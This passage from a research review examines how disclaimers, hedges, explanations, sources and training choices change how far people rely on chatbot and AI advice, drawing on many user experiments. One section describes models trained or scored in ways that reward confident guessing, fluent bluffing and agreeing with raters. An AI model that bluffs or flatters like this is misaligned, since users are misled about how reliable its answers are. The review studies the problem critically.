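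In the second experiment, the general warning clearly reduced errors. In the third, the same warning made no reliable difference while the AI was on, and warned people made eight times as many errors as people without AI. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still helped after the AI was off. By then, the unwarned group still differed reliably from people who had never used the AI, but the warned group no longer did. This evidence is indirect, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other.

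The second and third experiments may disagree only by chance. A rough calculation combining their published averages suggests that the warning reduced errors by about 9 percentage points while the AI was on (95% interval 1 to 16) and by about 12 points after it was turned off (95% interval 5 to 18). On these figures, the warning removed perhaps a third of the harm the AI did while on. The benefit may also be partly due to the comparison group having read only a sentence praising such systems.

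The warning did not noticeably stop people from using good advice. In the third experiment, the AI was right about the pictures with a narrow majority of the other colour. People without the AI got 13% of these pictures wrong, while people with it got 5% wrong if they had been warned and 3% if they had not. Over all 60 pictures, though, people with the AI made about twice as many errors as people without it, whether or not they had read the warning.

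### Calls for scepticism that changed little

A stronger warning does not necessarily work better. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran four experiments at Paderborn University and online, with 131 people in total. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. Everyone did the task alone first, then again on another day with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and finally 90% again.

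The study compares a mild warning with a strong one. All participants read that the AI might make errors. One group also read that these errors could be very obvious, that human intuition was useful for spotting them, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The strong warning had almost no effect. People who read it ended up agreeing with 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, compared with 46% and 86% for the other participants. A more sensitive analysis, which compared each person's performance with and without the AI, found that the strong warning slightly reduced the benefit of right advice but did not clearly reduce the harm from wrong advice. Only one of the four experiments pointed towards an overall benefit.

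Participants noticed when the AI got worse. Their trust in it fell and did not recover when the advice improved, according to Paderborn University's summary of the study. But they performed as well with the AI in the final blocks as in the first, which suggests that they were using its advice much as before.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues tested the wording that ChatGPT's users see. They had 186 fourth-year medical students choose between two diagnoses in each of three written cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. For some students, a prominent notice beside the feedback read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice did not change how often students took the advice, according to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*.

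This result supports a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. The researchers deliberately included signs of both diagnoses in the cases, so a student who changed their mind was not clearly making a mistake. Medical students probably already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, in which case the notice gave them no reason to change their behaviour.

### Telling people how good the AI is

In the lie-detection experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, the accuracy figures for the two weaker AIs did conflict with what people believed, and people who were told them relied on those AIs less. With the worst AI, knowing the figure kept people from losing accuracy. With the middling AI, which was right two times in five, people who knew the figure switched to its guess in 17% of transcripts, compared with 24% for people who did not, and got 44% of their answers correct instead of 38%. The best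 AI was about as accurate as people expected. Knowing its accuracy hardly changed how often they switched (23% and 25%), and their own accuracy rose by about ten percentage points either way.

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked people to estimate the AI's accuracy before they saw its guesses. This changed how often people switched to the worst AI and whether switching made them less accurate. Researchers who measure trust before reliance may therefore change the behaviour they want to study.

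### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how well people could do the tasks without help. On the pictures where Vicente and Matute's AI failed, people working alone were right 96% of the time, so a warned person only had to rely on their own judgment. Peters and Scharlau's participants did much worse alone. Their average score corresponds to roughly 68% correct answers, while the AI was right about 80% of the time overall. By the switching rule, they should usually have followed the AI except when it was at its worst, so telling such people to trust their intuition is poor advice.

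Researchers could test this by giving the same warning with easy and hard versions of one task, such as the tissue pictures task, which gets harder as the two colours approach an even split. If the explanation is right, the warning should help less as people's own accuracy falls towards the AI's. Many people ask chatbots about subjects they know little about, so they are probably more like Peters and Scharlau's participants than Vicente and Matute's.

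The content of the warning also matters, but what it adds to people's existing beliefs may matter more than whether it contains a number. An exact error rate worked in the lie-detection experiment, where it contradicted people's expectations. But Vicente and Matute's general warning reduced errors by 13 percentage points in their second experiment, not much less than the 16 points for the "20% wrong" warning in their first.

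A warning can also describe the cases in which an AI tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues call this kind more promising than a general warning, and cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. In the tissue task, people might be warned that the AI is unreliable when the two colours are nearly balanced. They could then check those pictures carefully and accept the rest of the advice. A company can write such a warning only if it knows where its system fails, and those failures are harder to identify for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

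Nobody has clearly separated the effect of repeating a warning from the effect of its wording. Vicente and Matute gave their warning once, before the task, as did Peters and Scharlau. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer did reduce overreliance, and suggest that it may have worked because it stayed on the screen throughout. But that experiment also used a different task and message. A fair test would show one group a warning at the start, a second group the same words beside every answer, and a third group the same words only beside answers that are more likely to be wrong.

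The experiments also differ in how well they could detect whether warnings made people ignore good advice. Vicente and Matute found no sign of this, but most of their pictures were so easy that people would have been right even if they had ignored the AI. Kıyak and colleagues could not measure it, because their cases had no clear right answer. The lie-detection experiment is more reassuring, because people kept using the best AI after learning its accuracy, though still too little.

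### Whether people stop noticing repeated warnings

Many people assume that chatbot users no longer notice the disclaimer. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports evidence of this "banner blindness" from a survey of 52 people, who rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one at the end in small print or bold, or in a banner at the top. People rated, from 1 to 5, how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

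The position of the disclaimer made no statistically significant difference. The claim of banner blindness is based on the texts about AI, where the disclaimer's influence was rated 3.11 on average with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 is not evidence of banner blindness, and people who never saw a disclaimer cannot usefully rate its influence. Todkar also did not track anyone's attention over time, so the survey could not have detected habituation, a declining response to something repeated.

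Better evidence comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues recorded brain activity and eye movements as people viewed security warnings over five working days. People paid less and less attention to the warnings, though their attention partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps also heeded permission warnings less over time. The decline was much smaller when the appearance of the warnings kept changing.

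Habituation to chatbot disclaimers is therefore plausible, but it may not work in the same way as habituation to security warnings, which interrupt people and require a decision. A line of small print under a chat window is easier to overlook, and many users may never have read it, just as about half the people shown labelled chatbot advertisements did not notice any advertising. Changing the look of a disclaimer might help users who have grown used to it, but those who never noticed it would need one that is harder to miss. Neither change would help people who read the disclaimer and learn nothing new from it.

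### Whether a warning makes an AI seem honest

The survey's ratings don't support another popular claim, that disclaimers generally backfire because an AI that admits its limits seems more honest. People trusted the texts about AI slightly less than those about medicine and about as much as those about finance. Todkar's evidence for the claim is a set of written comments, including one from a person who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. These comments show that some people think this way, but not how many, or whether they trusted the advice more as a result.

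Warnings showed no sign of raising trust in experiments that compared people with and without one. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had used the AI rated their trust in medical AI at 6.2 out of 9 if they had read the warning and 6.3 if they had not. Peters and Scharlau's strong warning did not measurably change trust either, though trust was estimated to be lower with the warning. The longer warning that Spearing and colleagues tested lowered trust.

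The claim may be truer of a system that reacts to a particular mistake. Holbrook and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot made an obvious error and responded to it with a humanlike face and voice. People found it more trustworthy than a neutral version that had made no error. They may have inferred that a machine that notices its own mistakes is more intelligent, which would be reasonable if the machine really could recognise them. A disclaimer that appears beside every answer, right or wrong, is no evidence that a system can recognise its mistakes.

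### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires more than a notice, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, reject its output, and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

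These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The experiments suggest that awareness alone is not enough to stop people from following an AI's errors. The uninformed students in the tissue experiment had a good idea of how often the AI was wrong and still followed its errors. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation does not define adequate human supervision. A company could show that its staff have read about automation bias without showing that they catch more mistakes.

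Training might protect people from bad AI advice better than a notice does, but not completely. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases. They could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions were error-free for some physicians and contained serious, deliberate errors for others. Those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much it helped.

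Most everyday chatbot use falls outside the high-risk rules. Article 50 of the Act requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and to make AI-generated content identifiable. It does not require them to say how often the AI is wrong, so a company can comply without warning people that the AI makes mistakes.

A disclaimer may also protect the company less than it hopes. Blanchard and colleagues describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and it held the airline responsible even though the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. Courts in several countries have also sanctioned lawyers who, like Feldman, filed citations that an AI had invented, treating the filings as the lawyers'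 failure to check their work rather than as excusable software errors.

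## Interface choices that change reliance on AI

As with a warning, a change to how an AI presents its answers succeeds only if people follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Researchers who count only the wrong answers people follow can mistake a bad design for a good one. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly, and its user follows 72 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. One new design makes the user ignore half of the answers they would have followed, whether right or wrong, so they follow 36 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Another helps them spot half of the wrong answers they would have followed, so they also follow 8 wrong answers but still follow all 72 right ones.

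| Invented example | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | User's correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| Less reliance on everything | 36 | 8 | 48 |
| Less reliance on wrong answers only | 72 | 8 | 84 |

Both new designs halve the number of wrong answers the user follows, but with the first the user also loses 28 correct answers. This loss can be hard to see in an experiment whose AI is wrong unusually often. With a chatbot that was right only half the time, the first design would lower the user's score only from 55 to about 53. Several of the experiments below used an AI that bad, so their overall accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a design would work with a more accurate AI.

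### A reminder, highlighting and an unstated answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice for three designs. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. People answered each question alone, then read one piece of advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a small bonus for accuracy. The advice was bad about as often as it was good.

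One group read the advice unchanged. Another also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability, to show them where to look. The last group read advice that didn't state the answer, so they had to follow the argument or finish the calculation to learn what the AI recommended.

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the reasoning questions after first disagreeing with it.

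| Version of the advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% |
| Answer unstated | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer moved both figures in the right direction. The other two designs clearly reduced reliance on wrong advice. People also seemed to take less of the right advice with those designs, though that could be due to chance. The disclaimer's advantage is uncertain too. Bo and colleagues judged it by the ratio of the two percentages, which rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). They made 36 comparisons, so about two would reach that level by chance even if none of the designs had any effect.

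In the jar task, the disclaimer did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad. Leaving out the final figure made people rely less on good and bad advice alike, as in the invented example. They moved more than halfway towards the AI's estimate 45% of the time, whether or not it was better than their own. With plain advice, they did so 80% of the time when the AI's estimate was better and 61% when it was not. They also spent much longer on the advice when they had to finish the calculation themselves.

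People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had used the advice well. On the reasoning questions, it rose more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, most clearly with highlighting. With the disclaimer, however, people who followed the AI gained less confidence from bad advice than from good advice. People also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice. They may have found the highlighting hard to interpret, because a word can have a low probability just because several synonyms would also have fitted.

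Participants in this experiment couldn't ask the AI questions. They also all answered alone first, which may itself protect people from bad advice. The designs might therefore have different effects on someone who goes straight to a chatbot.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation may mainly make an AI's answer more convincing, even though it gives people reasoning they could check for errors. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a prepared answer from a fictitious model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers included an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

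The last column below applies the same percentages to an AI that is right 80% of the time.

| Theta's response | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | People's accuracy | Accuracy if the AI were right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 53% | 65% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 52% | 69% |

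Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, so sources passed the two-sided test. Without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more than right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. But with a better AI, explanations would improve accuracy about as much as sources, because most of the answers that explanations led people to follow would be right. A design can therefore make people rely more on wrong answers and still leave them with more correct answers overall.

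Sources make checking easier, but people clicked on a link in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 never did. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the answers right, compared with 24% for people who had links but ignored them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so clicking may not explain all of the difference.

The links in this experiment also led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Adding them to an answer that had no explanation raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 even when Theta was wrong. Poor citations might also raise confidence without making errors easier to find.

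Visible contradictions can also warn people of an error. One of Theta's wrong answers stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions.

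Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested this more directly by using contradictory explanations for both right and wrong answers. People agreed with 62% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 85% of those with consistent ones. Drawing attention to contradictions would therefore help only if they were more common in wrong answers, as they were in Kim and colleagues' original material, where none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction.

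Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people hold real conversations with ChatGPT. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT in 33 of the 34 cases where its first answer was right, and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. They then had the participants try follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong, but people changed only 3 of 47 answers. Across both rounds, people gave the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest that being able to question a chatbot doesn't by itself protect people from its errors.

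### Explanations for doctors and lay people

An explanation may be more useful to someone who already has an answer in mind. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. Lay people judged whether moles in photographs were cancerous, and doctors listed possible diagnoses for skin diseases. Both groups saw an AI's prediction for each image, either unexplained or explained with similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or plain-language text from an LLM. Neither group conversed with the AI.

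Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news report on the study, that lay people became more accurate with every kind of explanation, mainly because they deferred to a good model. They deferred most to the LLM's explanations, which also made them more confident in their wrong answers. They found vague explanations more convincing, much as Forer's students were easily impressed by general statements. Doctors were better at resisting wrong predictions and did best with no explanation.

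Xu suggests that doctors use an explanation to test a diagnosis they already have, while lay people use it to form one. This is plausible, but the doctors had a different and harder task, so we can't conclude that expertise alone made the difference. The people who deferred most to the model had done worst on their own, so their deference is fairly sensible as long as the model is good.

### Answering before seeing the AI's view

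If Xu is right, lay people might also use an AI's advice better after forming their own opinion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. For each meal, a simulated AI suggested an ingredient to replace and four substitutes. People could not converse with the AI, which picked the right ingredient three-quarters of the time.

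Some people saw these suggestions and an explanation immediately. Others saw them only after answering, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. The researchers hoped these delays would give people time to think of an answer they could compare with the AI's. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestions | Designs that encourage thinking first |
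|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs that encouraged people to think first reduced misplaced reliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, people identified the ingredient about 67% of the time with these designs and 72% with immediate suggestions. The extra thinking therefore seems to have prevented some correct answers as well as some errors. In the skin study, too, lay people deferred more when they saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis, but Zewe does not say how this affected their use of right and wrong predictions.

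Buçinca and colleagues worried that their designs mostly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, but their evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, these people identified the right ingredient 21 percentage points more often with the new designs, and other people did so 17 points more often. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement, however, the other people did not reliably improve.

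### Questions that make people feel understood

Clarifying questions also delay the answer, but they seem to make people examine it less. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday choices with a chatbot, such as finding a smart lock that could be installed within a week. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. The researchers scripted the conversation and assembled the chatbot's recommendations from prepared paragraphs.

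Each person received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one of them, for example by suggesting a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People could use a recommendation as it was or ask for changes.

| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound recommendation | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation | 39% | 52% |
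| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions increased reliance on good and bad recommendations by similar amounts. People who had answered them felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they did not trust the chatbot measurably more overall. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in a topic the chatbot had asked about, perhaps because they felt it had already dealt with that topic. When the error was elsewhere, they accepted 43%, not much more than the 39% among people who got no questions.

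However, people who answered the questions also received recommendations that fitted their preferences better. Some of the others reasonably turned down sound recommendations because they wanted something different. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of a better-fitting answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that chatbots check their recommendations more carefully on topics they have asked users about, since users are less likely to check those themselves.

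### Machines, tools and companions

A company can also influence how people think of a chatbot before they use it. Chen and colleagues showed some of their 604 participants one of three short videos, which presented LLMs as machines that produce text by a known process, as tools for particular tasks, or as possible companions. The rest saw no video. Everyone then answered factual questions with help from Theta, which gave one prepared answer to each question.

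The companion video made people credit LLMs with more mental abilities, such as having intentions, but it did not make them follow more of Theta's answers. Average agreement was between 74% and 77% in all four groups. This counts against the idea that people defer to chatbots mainly because they think chatbots have minds, at least for factual questions. The result might differ for someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a divorce after months of friendly conversation.

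People who had seen the machine video were less likely than the others to follow contradictory answers; they agreed with 57% of them. Learning how LLMs work may have made them more alert to faults. But contradictory answers were right as often as they were wrong, and the main analysis did not examine whether the video affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently, so it cannot show that people became better at rejecting wrong ones.

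### Doubting an answer without checking it

An interface can make people doubt an answer without making them check it. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish between scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification and reliance. They apply this distinction to chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital. A passenger might doubt what an airline's chatbot says about refunds but buy the ticket anyway, either without looking up the policy or after misreading it.

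Nearly all the reviewed studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. Without that measurement, researchers can't tell whether a design failed because people didn't notice a problem or because they noticed one and did nothing about it. If an AI states a refund rule, people who already doubt it may need a link to the policy, while people who don't doubt it first need a reason to look.

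Results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that vague suspicion does little good. At the end of their experiment, they explained the planted errors and asked people whether they had noticed them. People who said they had noticed the specific error kept the flawed paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected that something was wrong kept it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Hindsight may have influenced what people remembered, but a design that creates only a general sense of doubt may not change their decisions.

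Direct tests of organisations' own chatbots are rare, so Blanchard and colleagues draw mostly on related experiments. In one, by Bean and colleagues, members of the public used LLMs to help identify medical conditions and decide what to do in ten scenarios. They did no better than people who used their usual resources, even though the models performed well alone. A hospital could therefore choose an accurate model and patients might still make poor decisions with it.

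Blanchard and colleagues also found no study that tested whether people check answers on some subjects more carefully than others. Nobody therefore knows whether a patient checks a hospital chatbot's medical advice more carefully than its directions to the car park.

### When friction is worth its cost

Companies may object that users will abandon a chatbot that slows them down, and there is some evidence for this. People liked the chatbot better when it asked clarifying questions and disliked highlighting, but the clarifying questions also made them check less. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI's suggestions were wrong, people performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least.

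But the dislike was mild. When people rated how much they would like to use the system often, the designs that encouraged people to think first scored 3.6 out of 5 and immediate suggestions scored 3.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Working without AI scored 3.1. These participants were paid and could not switch to a faster product, so real users might be less patient. Some useful designs are also popular. Kim and colleagues found that adding sources to a bare, correct answer raised people's rating of its justification from 2.6 to 4.5 out of 7.

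A company can also save users time by slowing them down only when an error is likely or serious. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and each answer takes two minutes to check. Checking them all takes 200 minutes. If the chatbot can flag 20 answers that include six of the errors, checking only those takes 40 minutes and finds six of the 10 errors.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues gave about 300 chess players help from an accurate AI only at critical moments. The AI either showed them the best move or just alerted them that the position was important. Players did better with either kind of help than alone. Recommended moves helped more with the immediate decision, but players then made more mistakes on later moves, when they had no guidance. Alerts improved both the immediate decision and the moves that followed, apparently because players kept thinking for themselves.

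This experiment tested alerts from a reliable AI. It did not test whether people could catch an AI's mistakes, and it did not involve conversation. A chess program can identify critical positions much more easily than a chatbot can identify its own errors. A chatbot could still flag answers it gives a low probability, or slow people down before high-stakes actions such as taking a drug or sending money.

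The right kind of help also depends on the user. For expert chess players, alerts provided more than 70% of the benefit of recommended moves, but weaker players gained less from alerts and often needed more explicit help. Similarly, someone who knows little about medicine may gain little from a reminder to think carefully about a drug dose, and more from a direct link to a pharmacist.

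## Training choices that change how far users rely on a model

A company can also change the answers themselves by training the model differently. Training affects how sure a model sounds, how friendly it is, how readily it agrees with people and whether it ever declines to answer, and users respond to all of these.

A language model first learns to predict text from documents. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, often by asking people to compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. These raters can't check every claim, so they may prefer an answer because it sounds right. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the automated systems trained to imitate their judgments learn the same preference. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters also prefer answers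 that agree with them.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests developers use to compare models also encourage bluffing. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's average score whenever it has any chance of being right. A model with a 20% chance, for example, scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and zero if it declines to answer.

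If a wrong answer instead costs one point, the same guess earns

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

and the model does better to decline. Guessing now pays only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A test can set any other threshold t by deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. A guess with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. To discourage answers that are less than 90% likely to be right, for example, a test should deduct nine points for each error.

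Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer with invented facts. They want the scoring of popular benchmarks changed, because adding a few honesty tests would have little effect while companies still competed on the old benchmarks. They also propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers.

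The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much benchmarks influence what companies do. Developers can penalise errors in their own training whatever the public tests reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes training that gives one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and an adjustable penalty for a wrong answer.

A penalty also helps only if a model can tell when it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. But models seem to have some usable sense of their uncertainty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), whether GPT-4o declined to answer depended mainly on its confidence, and it declined half the time when its confidence was about 77%. By the formula above, a model should behave this way if the penalty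 for an error is about 3.3 points.

### Wrong answers and declined answers

Two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how often they mislead people. The AA-Omniscience benchmark counts declined answers separately from wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to get right, and measures how often the model answered them wrongly instead of declining. The blog Live in the Future quotes rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all of which now have successors. The blog misreads these as shares of all questions, and concludes from this that GPT-5.5 gave more wrong answers than right ones.

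Suppose two models each get 57 of 100 questions right, and one has the highest of these rates and the other the lowest.

| Invented example | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 86% | 57 | 37 | 6 | 57 | 20 |
| Rate of 36% | 57 | 15 | 28 | 57 | 42 |

The model that seldom declines to answer is right in 61% of the answers it gives, compared with 79% for the model that declines more often. A user who knew this should rely more on the second model's answers, even though an ordinary accuracy test would rank the two models equally.

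A model can also ask for missing information instead of guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once without a key detail, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models answered 98% of the full questions, and 39% of those answers were wrong. When the detail was missing, they asked for it or declined to answer 34% of the time, and 52% of the answers they did give were wrong. They mentioned the missing context or what they had assumed in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

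These error rates probably overstate how often the models err in ordinary use. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer options that the models never saw, so even the full version made no sense. The researchers had also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats. Their scoring illustrates the problem with benchmarks, because two raters at first marked many requests for clarification as errors, and the researchers had to relabel 247 replies.

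### Advice from a model that sometimes declines

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether people take more advice from an AI that sometimes withholds it. Their 455 participants made eight decisions about personal finance, each with two good options and two or three bad ones. They chose alone, read the AI's advice and could then change their choice. Some participants saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. These participants had read that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, but the researchers chose the two decisions at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

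Among the 30% of people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% of those with the selective AI accepted its advice on the last two decisions, compared with 38% of those whose AI had always advised. Among everyone else, 68% of those with the selective AI and 73% of those with the other AI accepted the advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people tire of comparing an AI's advice with their own view, so they welcome a break. But on the two occasions when the other group got no advice, the AI advised the comparison group to switch to the other good option, whatever they had chosen. Confident people in that group who had already chosen well may instead have stopped listening because the AI had contradicted them for no good reason.

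The experiment shows that when an AI declines to answer some questions, some people can become more receptive to the answers it does give. That would be reasonable if the AI declined when it was likely to be wrong, but these people's only evidence that theirs did was the researchers' description. Because the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment doesn't show whether declining reduces misplaced reliance.

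### Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but"

A model can also answer but say it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 Americans eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight correctly, and everyone could search the web. For some people, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". For others, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were as common on right answers as on wrong ones.

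The table shows how often people ended up with the right answer.

| Version | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" raised people's overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, apparently by making them follow fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Perhaps people read impersonal hedges as comments on the subject and first-person hedges as comments on the AI. Consistent with this, 21% of the first-person group attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group.

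A hedge placed at random can work as a general warning, even though it gives no information about whether a particular answer is right. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers still got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. People also searched the web more often after a first-person hedge (34% of the time, compared with 23%). This helped because the AI was wrong half the time and the web was a better source. People without the AI did best, at 74%. With a more accurate AI, random hedges would mostly send people to check answers that were already right.

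To help people decide which answers to check, hedges have to appear more often on wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues found hedges on 24.7% of their models' wrong answers and 11.1% of the right ones. If a model that is right 80% of the time hedged at those rates, the chance that a hedged answer was right would be

0.80 × 0.111 / (0.80 × 0.111 + 0.20 × 0.247) = 0.64

A hedge should therefore lower a user's confidence from 80% to 64%. An answer without a hedge should raise it only to about 83%, because three-quarters of wrong answers also had no hedge. A user who was 55% sure of a different answer should still accept the hedged one, at least on a two-option question.

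*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much it matters where an AI hedges. In a joint task, hedging all 36 of an AI partner's wrong turns and none of its right ones reduced people's acceptance of the wrong turns from 59% to 34% and barely changed their acceptance of the right ones. In another version, the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, and they fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% on those wrong turns, a drop that could be due to chance, and from 87% to 49% on the right ones. Although more than two-thirds of these hedges were on wrong turns, someone who judged all 42 hedged turns would, at those rates, accept about five fewer wrong ones and about five fewer right ones.

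The wording of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I am certain it's" 96%. Hedges had much less influence in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people still agreed with nearly three-quarters of hedged answers. In that experiment, a full paragraph with sources followed each hedge, which may have reassured people.

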